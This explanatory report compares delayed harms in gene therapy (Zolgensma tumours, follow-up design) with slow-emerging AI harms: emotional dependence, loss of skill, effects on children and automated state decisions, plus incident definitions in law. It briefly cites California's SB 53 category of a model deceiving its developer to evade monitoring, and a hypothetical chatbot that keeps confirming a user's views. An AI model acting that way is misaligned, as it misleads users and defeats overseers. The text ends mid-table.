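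The FDA (2026) announced on 6 November that it had received postmarketing adverse event reports of malignancies in patients treated with Zolgensma. Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026), which relays the notice, lists tumours in the brain, spinal region, other nerves and kidney. Three of the tumours involved the proto-oncogene GLI1. In two of these, laboratories found that the vector's promoter had inserted in or just upstream of the gene. The FDA confirmed that the product caused those two cancers and is still investigating the cause of the third.

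News of the tumours was spreading among families before the FDA's notice. *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma* (McKenzie, 2026) describes families hearing about tumours at neurology appointments and warning others through social media. After patient organisations circulated the reports, the manufacturer, Novartis, confirmed nine cases on 5 November (Gardner, 2026, *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*). Novartis said it had notified health authorities after each one. Both children with vector DNA in their chromosomes have been treated and remain under medical observation (trend.at, 2026, *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Zolgensma-Behandlung*).

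Novartis had long-term follow-up studies under way throughout. In March 2021 it described two, with some children already more than five years past treatment. Neither Novartis nor the FDA has said that those studies found the tumours. The FDA's description suggests that the tumours came to light through passive reporting, although a doctor taking part in a follow-up study can also file such a report. The agency is now reviewing whether the studies are adequate.

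Passive reporting succeeded in one respect, since it could draw on every hospital that had treated a child. But a report of a child's tumour does not show what caused it. Someone had to preserve the tissue, look for vector DNA and find where it had inserted in the genome. Cathomen (2026), in *Novartis meldet Tumorfälle nach Gentherapie Zolgensma*, gives a cautionary example from a child treated for Krabbe disease with a different AAV product. A fragment of the vector had activated GLI1 even though it lacked the therapeutic gene. A laboratory that tested only for that gene could have wrongly cleared the product.

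The FDA has concluded that the benefits of Zolgensma still outweigh its risks, because untreated SMA is often fatal in early childhood. It also applied the tumour warning to Itvisma, a version for older patients that doctors inject into the fluid around the spinal cord. Nobody has reported a tumour after Itvisma, but it contains the same vector and construct, and it had been on the American market for less than a year.

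### What a small trial can rule out

Trials before approval had little chance of finding a tumour risk as low as Zolgensma's appears to be. If none of a trial's n participants develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If each person has a risk p, and one person's outcome does not affect another's, then the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

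(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Zolgensma's American pivotal trial (the trial a company mainly relies on for approval), STR1VE, treated 22 infants. None developed tumours, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3/22, or about 14 percent, for the tumour risk. The exact calculation gives just under 13 percent, because the rule is slightly loose for small trials. A risk of one in ten would therefore have been compatible with the result.

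Suppose, for illustration, that the true risk is nine in 6,000, or one in 667. The chance of seeing at least one tumour among 22 infants would then be about 3 percent. For a 95 percent chance, investigators would need about 2,000 children, roughly twice as many patients as Novartis (2021) reported had been treated worldwide in the first seven years of trials and sales. No company could run a trial that large for a disease as rare as SMA before selling the product, so only follow-up after approval can include enough patients.

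The rule also covers only the period of observation. The nine SCID-X1 children in the early reports had no serious adverse events for about 30 months, which put an upper limit on the risk for that period but not for later years. In a trial for another immune disorder, Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, one of ten patients had an adverse effect within two years, but seven had developed leukaemia by five years, according to *Insulators to Improve the Safety of Retroviral Vectors for HIV Gene Therapy*. A much larger trial that stopped at two years would have estimated the two-year risk more precisely but still missed most of the harm.

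### Why report counts are not rates

Cathomen argues that dividing nine tumours by 6,000 children, which gives 0.15 percent, does not produce a reliable rate, because the treatment may not have caused every tumour, the children have been observed for different lengths of time, and the laboratory work is incomplete. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Zolgensma* (2026) attributes the figure of more than 6,000 children to a Novartis letter quoted by the patient organisation SMA Europe.

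Calculating an incidence rate requires the number of new cases, the size of the group and the length of follow-up, all of which are uncertain here. Doctors may not have reported every tumour, particularly if they did not suspect a treatment given years before, so there could be more than nine cases.

The number treated is also a poor measure of how long tumours have had to appear. Novartis counted a little over 1,000 treated children in March 2021, so most of the 6,000 received Zolgensma less than six years before the announcement. Researchers therefore add up person-years, the time each person has spent under observation. One child observed for six years counts as much as six children observed for one year each. A doctor who has lost touch with a child cannot supply that child's observation time.

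In wealthy countries, roughly 15 to 20 of every 100,000 children develop cancer each year. If 6,000 children were treated with Zolgensma an average of four years ago, about four cancers would be expected over those 24,000 person-years even if the treatment had no effect. Several of the nine reported tumours could therefore be coincidental. The insertions in GLI1 are much stronger evidence than the count, but they establish a cause in two children and don't show how large the risk is for the rest.

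Larger collections of reports have the same weakness. Institut de Myologie's *A Europe-wide analysis of Zolgensma® side effects* covers 661 reports, describing 2,744 reactions, that European doctors, patients and companies filed between January 2019 and September 2023. Fever made up 6.3 percent of the reactions, but the reports can't show what share of treated children had a fever, because they leave out children who had no reaction or whose doctors did not report one. Publicity can also make a product appear to become more dangerous by prompting more people to file reports.

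A cohort study avoids some of this, because researchers know how many people they are studying and can examine cases closely. *Risk of Second Tumors and T-Cell Lymphoma after CAR T-Cell Therapy* (Hamilton et al., 2024) looked at 724 patients treated at Stanford and found one T-cell lymphoma, with no evidence that the vector had caused it. But one event in 724 people is consistent with a wide range of risks, and the typical patient had been observed for little more than a year.

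### Was five years the wrong period for AAV?

The Zolgensma cases show a weakness in how the FDA set its five-year follow-up period for AAV vectors. The FDA based that period largely on how seldom these vectors integrate. Rare integration is a good reason to expect few cancers, but it is little help in estimating how long a cancer would take to grow after an insertion. A vector that seldom integrates might need a very large follow-up group and the same fifteen years as any other vector. The cases do not yet show that five years is too short, because that depends partly on the dates of diagnosis and the evidence is still early.

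In the older cases, a five-year limit would have missed at least two of the six SCID-X1 leukaemias and one of the first seven blood cancers after Skysona. Tumours after AAV may well appear sooner or later, because they arise in different tissues. Nobody yet knows how many will take ten years to appear, because no child treated after Zolgensma's approval in May 2019 was more than seven and a half years past treatment at the time of the announcement. Under a five-year plan, the first of those children would have left follow-up in 2024.

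The risk was also foreseeable. Cathomen points out that researchers described tumours in mice after AAV gene therapy in 2001. Later animal work showed that inserted vector sequences could activate nearby genes, and Zolgensma's American label warned of a theoretical risk. In 2026, before the Zolgensma announcement, researchers published the first two human cases, the child with Krabbe disease and another with mucopolysaccharidosis type I, both treated with experimental AAV products. A sponsor could have taken either the animal evidence or these cases as a reason to extend follow-up for everyone already treated.

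The last SCID-X1 leukaemia appeared at fourteen years, close to the end of the fifteen-year follow-up that the FDA now recommends for such vectors, so harms could also appear after follow-up ends. A fixed period lets sponsors budget and patients know what they are agreeing to. But a period set before anyone has seen the harm is a guess about latency, so the plan should list the evidence that would lead to an extension.

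### Patients who stop attending, and programmes that change owners

Even a well-chosen follow-up period is of little use if patients drop out. Nicole Verdun, by then a former regulator, spoke on a panel at the Boston meeting organised by the American Society for Transplantation and Cellular Therapy (ASTCT) in November 2026. Kariyawasam-Chavez reports that she said patients become harder to keep in a study once they feel healthy. A family told that a treatment may be a cure can reasonably wonder why their child needs a check-up every year.

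Some families decline long-term follow-up. *Five-Year Extension Results of the Phase 1 START Trial* (Mendell et al., 2021) reports that the first Zolgensma trial, START, treated 15 infants, and that two families declined to take part in the long-term study. The study therefore lost 13 percent of a very small group before it began.

Small yearly losses of participants add up over fifteen years. If 2 percent of those remaining leave each year, about 74 percent will be left at the end. If 5 percent leave each year, only 46 percent will be. In a study of 100 people with no observed cancers, the rule of three gives an upper limit on cancer risk of 3 percent if everyone stays, but about 6.5 percent if the investigators know the outcomes of only 46 people.

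Losing participants can bias the results, just as selective enrolment can bias a registry, and this is a worse problem than the smaller sample. People may leave because they are well and have no reason to travel, because they are too ill to attend, or because they have moved to a hospital where staff don't know about the study. Enrolling more participants cannot correct the bias, so investigators have to find out what happened to the people who left, for example by checking cancer and death registers.

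Companies can also be sold or close before follow-up ends. Verdun noted that gene therapy programmes change owners while the duty to follow patients remains attached to particular sponsors. For example, two investment firms bought Bluebird Bio, the maker of Skysona, in 2025, and it now operates as Genetix Biotherapeutics. The boys in the Skysona trials still need observation into the 2030s, whatever happens to the company.

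Verdun also criticised the passive reporting system used after approval, which may not supply the repeated observations needed to detect some delayed harms. Sonali Chaudhury, a physician at Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago, wanted academic hospitals to run the broader collection of outcomes. Chaudhury leads ReGenT, a consortium of more than 55 treatment centres that pools experience with commercial gene therapies for diseases other than cancer. Hospitals may keep in touch with a patient after a company has lost interest, and a shared system could compare several products. But hospitals would need money and common records, and patients would not want to answer the same questions twice. The panel did not propose moving the manufacturers' legal duties to the hospitals.

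## Which AI harms emerge slowly, and how strong is the evidence?

Four kinds of harm from AI could plausibly take years to show: emotional dependence and isolation, loss of skill, effects on children's development, and wrongful decisions by institutions that rely on automated systems. Short experiments show that AI can change how attached people feel to a chatbot and how well they work without help. Studies lasting a year or more have found small or inconsistent effects, and the year-long chatbot studies enrolled only adults. The best-documented case of a country recognising serious harm years late is the Dutch childcare benefits affair. It began long before ChatGPT, and its victims had never used the system involved.

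### How acceptable answers could add up to harm

Companies often test a chatbot by checking its individual answers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper from October, argues that a chatbot can pass every such check and still do harm over time. In its hypothetical example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and keep confirming them, until the person finds it hard to consider any other.

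They give three reasons why harm of this kind is hard to see:

- **Salience and observability.** Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it. A gradual change in a user's confidence or openness to other views leaves no such record.
- **Attribution.** If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because of the isolation, or both.
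- **Measurement.** Researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline. An average can also hide a minority who are doing badly.

Li and colleagues also caution that repeated use is not harmful in itself. People return to an assistant to learn, to get through a difficult task or to feel less lonely, all of which can be good for them. A researcher who suspects harm therefore has to name a specific adverse outcome and test whether AI use contributes to it. If a harm is hard to detect, that is a reason to design better studies, but it is not evidence that the harm exists.

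### Emotional dependence and isolation

A chatbot is available at any hour and rarely disagrees. A lonely person may find quick relief in talking to it, return more often, spend less time with other people and end up lonelier. Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that users who get used to a companion without needs or bad moods may become less tolerant of the ordinary friction of human relationships. Researchers have measured parts of this process but have not yet observed all of it in the same people.

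Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. It was a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

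Participants who talked for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial and socialised less. They also reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. These associations were small. The regression coefficient, which measures how much an outcome changes as daily use rises, was 0.03 for loneliness (on a 1 to 4 scale) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (on a 1 to 5 scale).

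The trial's main weakness is that participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked more. Overall, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Use was also low, averaging 5.3 minutes a day.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied the chatbot's personality. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted a model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent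 completed the trial.

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by almost as much. But the warm versions became less appealing over time. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Wanting something more while enjoying it less can be an early sign of dependence, and 23 percent of participants showed this pattern. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person will develop this pattern.

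Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). The emotional-topic group ended up in about the same state as 1,506 people in a parallel trial who had only one conversation, so they may have missed out on a benefit without being harmed. That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

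*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The study randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships.

Some short studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without one. In another study it covers, daily texting with a companion eased loneliness, but less than daily texting with a human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

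Three studies published in 2026 followed people for about a year. The largest, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times. At least one survey was answered by 2,149 people, and 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

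That second result depends on one question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, which they describe as more stable, chatbot use no longer predicted a significant decline. This null result deserves at least as much weight as the headline finding. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, twice, about twelve months apart. Heavy use at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being at the second, but it had an indirect link because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who used it heavily at the second survey had lower well-being. Through this indirect link, one standard deviation more use at the first survey went with 0.03 standard deviations less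 well-being at the second. Heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of the link between use and well-being at the second survey. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in that survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots.

The study also had severe loss to follow-up. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, only 439 answered the second, mostly because the others had left the recruitment website the researchers used to contact them. That is a loss of 63 percent in one year, more than a gene therapy study would lose in fifteen years if 5 percent of its remaining patients left each year. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who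 didn't return.

A five-week experiment in 2024 found that people became more attached to their chatbots but no more dependent on them. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the original 149 participants for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. Those who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, even purely practical ones, scored higher on problematic use. This link was explained mainly by people using AI to manage their feelings, and much less by how often they used it. A follow-up study that recorded only hours of use would therefore miss the main factor. The 2026 study was small, however, and it measured problematic use only once, so it cannot show that anyone's use had become more problematic.

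Some users may be at higher risk than these averages show. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Here too, low well-being could be a cause of companion use as well as a result of it.

Together, the trials give good evidence that a chatbot's design can change people's attachment within a month. Whether years of use make people lastingly more isolated is still conjecture.

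### Loss of skill

AI could cause experienced workers to lose skills they no longer practise and prevent learners from acquiring them. Denton and colleagues point out that people need expertise to check an AI system's work, so the system may erode the skills needed to supervise it.

Some of the best evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals already record how often each doctor finds one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

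*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the doctors used AI in some examinations but not in others. The study compares only examinations done without AI, 1,443 in total, from the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

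If AI caused the drop, doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience became noticeably worse within months. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

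Two longer studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

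| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. This does not directly contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. Their trial also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

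In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023 at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to do well, and the rates of doctors who had started low did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

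AI may even help people who are still learning endoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

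Evidence from other medical work is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise.

Experiments on learning offer stronger evidence of cause because researchers can decide at random who gets the AI, but these experiments are also much shorter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent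 for the others, and skipped more.

The first experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before providing any AI. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 versus 77 percent), and the difference in skipped problems was no longer significant. People who mostly asked for answers did worse than people who asked for hints, but participants chose how to use the assistant. Each session took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the experiments did not test whether the effect would last until the next day.

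Some studies used real coursework. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI than pupils who practised without one. A chatbot designed to give hints reduced the harm. Barcaui (2025) tested undergraduates 45 days after they had studied a topic, an unusually long gap for this research. Those who had studied with ChatGPT answered 57.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5 percent for those who had not.

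Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Those who could use AI scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand. The engineers took the quiz right after the tasks, and nobody tested them again months later. By then, the AI group might have caught up, or the gap might have widened with each new library.

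Everyday school data are a poor substitute for such tests. Students often do better on homework, where they can use AI, than in supervised exams, where they can't. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that homework and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap does not measure the effect of AI.

It is well established that people who let AI do an exercise for them often learn less from it. Nobody has yet shown that this leaves them less capable years later, or that experienced professionals permanently lose skills they once had.

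### Effects on children's development

Children are still learning to concentrate, tolerate frustration and make friends. An adult who relies on AI may lose an ability, but a child might not develop it, so researchers would have no earlier level to compare against. A child might also benefit. A shy teenager could rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then find it easier to have with a friend.

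The evidence is weakest for this harm. Many young people are exposed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12 percent used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. But the year-long studies of loneliness, well-being and problematic use all recruited adults, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was almost 40. The Turkish experiment involved pupils, but it measured only their mathematics, over a few sessions.

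A small average effect in adults is a poor guide to the effect on children. Li and colleagues note that the effects of media can depend on a person's stage of development, and that the same amount of use can go with better well-being in one adolescent and worse in another.

Some feared outcomes also lie far in the future. A child who began talking to chatbots at ten, in 2023, will turn 25 in 2038. Until then, no study can show whether that child has trouble forming close relationships at 25, though researchers could look for earlier signs such as fewer friendships or poorer concentration at school.

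### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. From 2013 until around the end of the decade, it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials received scores without an explanation of what had produced them.

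The consequences of a check could be ruinous. For a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, the authority could demand back a whole year's benefit, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Official recognition came slowly:

- **2013:** The tax authority begins using the risk model.
- **2014:** It stops payments to hundreds of families who used the same childminding agency.
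- **2017:** The National Ombudsman criticises its treatment of those families.
- **2018:** Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL begin to uncover the wider affair.
- **2020:** The data protection authority finds the use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory. In December, a parliamentary committee describes what happened to parents as an unprecedented injustice.
- **2021:** The government resigns in January. Amnesty publishes its account of the model in October.

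Five years passed between the first use of the model and the first national press investigations, and more than seven before the parliamentary committee reported. The harm itself came quickly. Parents knew something was wrong as soon as the demand for repayment arrived, and many complained or went to court, but it took years for anyone with power to believe them and see that their cases formed a pattern. A regular count of who was being checked, by nationality and income, could have exposed the problem much sooner.

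It is also hard to say how much of the harm the model caused. It helped select families for checks, but people wrote the rule that allowed officials to demand full repayment, and the highest administrative court upheld that rule until 2019. Officials on a fraud team, not the model, singled out the families from the childminding agency. The same rules would have ruined families picked at random, though the burden would have fallen less heavily on foreigners.

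Even in such a notorious case, researchers need a comparison group, because an accurate count of terrible events can easily suggest the wrong cause. The authorities had placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, and many people blamed the affair. When Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar families outside the affair, it found no sign that the affair had led to more child protection orders. Families in financial trouble already have a high rate of such orders. The finding doesn't excuse what happened to the parents.

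### How far the studies fall short of the feared harms

Most of the studies end long before the harms that people worry about would be expected to appear.

| Feared harm | When it might show | Longest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting isolation or dependence | After years of regular use | About 12 months, in Folk and Dunn, Zhang and colleagues and Suh and colleagues |
| Professionals losing a skill | Over a career of 30 years or more | Three years at one hospital, in Okumura and colleagues; three and a half years for the whole trial in Pedersen and colleagues |
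| Learners failing to gain a skill | In the first years of working life | 45 days, in Barcaui's study of undergraduates |
| Altered development in children | In adolescence or early adulthood, up to 15 years later | A few school sessions, measuring mathematics only |

Part of the gap is unavoidable. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so even a study that began that day would now have only four years of data. The year-long chatbot studies began in 2024 or later.

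The earliest of the six leukaemias in the SCID-X1 gene therapy trials appeared after two years, so a twelve-month study would have found none of them. Small effects after a year of chatbot use are likewise weak evidence about the effects after ten years. They might grow, or they might fade as people get bored with their chatbots, which participants in the British trial had begun to do within a month.

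Doctors in the gene therapy trials could check patients' blood for an early warning. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a measurable change that comes before the feared harm, such as a drop in unaided performance or in time spent with friends. Researchers have found drops in unaided performance in short experiments, and a weak association between AI use and less time with friends after a year. They could keep measuring both in the same people for as long as they have funding.

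## What would count as a delayed adverse event for AI?

Anyone planning follow-up for AI needs a list of harms to look for and a rule for deciding whom to observe. The FDA has both for gene therapy, but its definition of a delayed adverse event depends on dates that don't exist for most AI use. Existing definitions of AI incidents don't solve this problem, because lawmakers wrote them mainly for sudden failures.

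### Why the FDA's definition does not carry over

A gene therapy trial has a known treatment date and a planned end to active follow-up, and the FDA calls an adverse event delayed only if it occurs after that point. The agency also assumes an "acute exposure" in its definition of persistence, which usually means a single treatment.

A teenager who has talked to a chatbot most evenings since 2024 has neither date. The habit grew gradually and has not stopped, and there was never a trial. Under a literal reading of the FDA's definition, none of the teenager's later troubles would count as delayed, because no follow-up period has ended.

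For AI, follow-up could start when regular use begins. "Regular" would then need a definition, such as at least once a week for three months. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and began using it daily in 2025 would count as exposed from 2025.

### What existing schemes would make reportable

Two hypothetical cases show what the existing definitions cover. Both involve a hospital that uses an AI tool to find polyps during colonoscopies.

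- **Data breach:** A flaw in the tool lets an outsider copy 40,000 patients' records in one night.
- **Loss of skill:** The tool works as advertised for three years. Meanwhile, the doctors get worse at finding polyps without it, and their detection rate in unaided examinations falls from 28 to 22 percent.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act counts an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" as serious if it causes, even indirectly, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems should apply this definition. The Commission expected the reporting duty to start in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it.

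The data breach would probably be reportable. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the Commission wants reports of infringements that significantly interfere with such rights on a large scale, so a leak of a dozen records might not qualify.

The loss of skill would not be reportable, although the Commission's list of health harms is broad and includes chronic disease, impairment of a bodily function, and psychological disease serious enough to disrupt daily life. The harm must result from an incident or malfunction of the AI system. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as well as the provider has stated. Its examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. In the hospital, the doctors' accuracy has dropped, but the tool is doing exactly what its provider promised.

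A missed cancer would not change this. The Commission counts indirect harm, as when an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and the doctor therefore misses a disease, but in that example the system made an error. If a doctor who has lost skill misses a polyp while working without AI, there is no faulty output to report.

The polyp detector is also a medical device, so under the AI Act its provider has to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Harm to health falls under the older law on medical devices, whose definition of an incident includes "any undesirable side-effect". A regulator could perhaps stretch that phrase to cover a doctor's loss of skill, though the drafters probably had patients in mind.

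**California's SB 53.** The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
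- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Neither hospital case qualifies, because a polyp detector is not a frontier model and patient records are not model weights. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if someone is hurt. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to events that result in harm.

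California's law on catastrophic AI risk would not cover slow harm, even if a frontier model caused it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in a "single incident". The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. Sixty deaths from polyps missed over three years would not be a single incident, and the model would have done none of these things. Legislators left slow harm out deliberately because they designed the law for disasters.

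The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest wording. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

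The tool does not have to fail, because ordinary use is enough to qualify. The loss of skill would be a hazard as soon as it put patients at risk, and an incident once a missed polyp harmed someone. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and that the phrase "series of events" is meant to allow for this.

But these definitions don't require anyone to report, and the OECD's reporting form is poorly suited to slow harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items, of which seven are mandatory. The form includes "overreliance" as a possible link between a system and an incident, but the date of first occurrence and the system's version are optional, and there is no item for how long a person had used the system. It also has no items for reversibility, timeframe or cumulative effects, which the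 2024 paper had listed among the dimensions of harm.

| Scheme | Data breach | Loss of skill over three years |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's draft interprets it | Probably reportable, because it is large | Not reportable |
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| OECD definitions (no duty to report) | Incident | Hazard, then an incident once a patient is harmed |

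Widening the legal duties would not by itself solve the problem. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Stanford researchers Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting requirements can discourage participation or swamp the system with poor data. They would at first require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. That is sensible for passive reporting, but a follow-up study can also include milder and slower harms, because investigators ask everyone the same questions and companies don't have to guess what is reportable.

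### A working definition

The following definition is this reference's own construction, and no regulator has adopted it.

A delayed adverse event for AI is a named harmful outcome that comes to light at least twelve months after a person began regular exposure to an AI system. The outcome must be new or worse since that exposure began, cross a stated threshold, and last for a stated minimum period. Investigators record it whether or not AI caused it, then compare its frequency with the background rate and grade their confidence that AI contributed.

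The twelve-month cutoff is a judgement, based on the fact that the longest studies of chatbot users have lasted about a year, so ordinary research has some chance of finding earlier harms. Investigators would still record a harm found in month eight, but as an ordinary adverse event. The definition also covers harms that began early and went unnoticed, but not dormant flaws in software.

Before the study begins, investigators would fill in the details for each product. These entries are illustrations.

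| Part of the definition | Experienced doctor using a polyp detector | Teenager using a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
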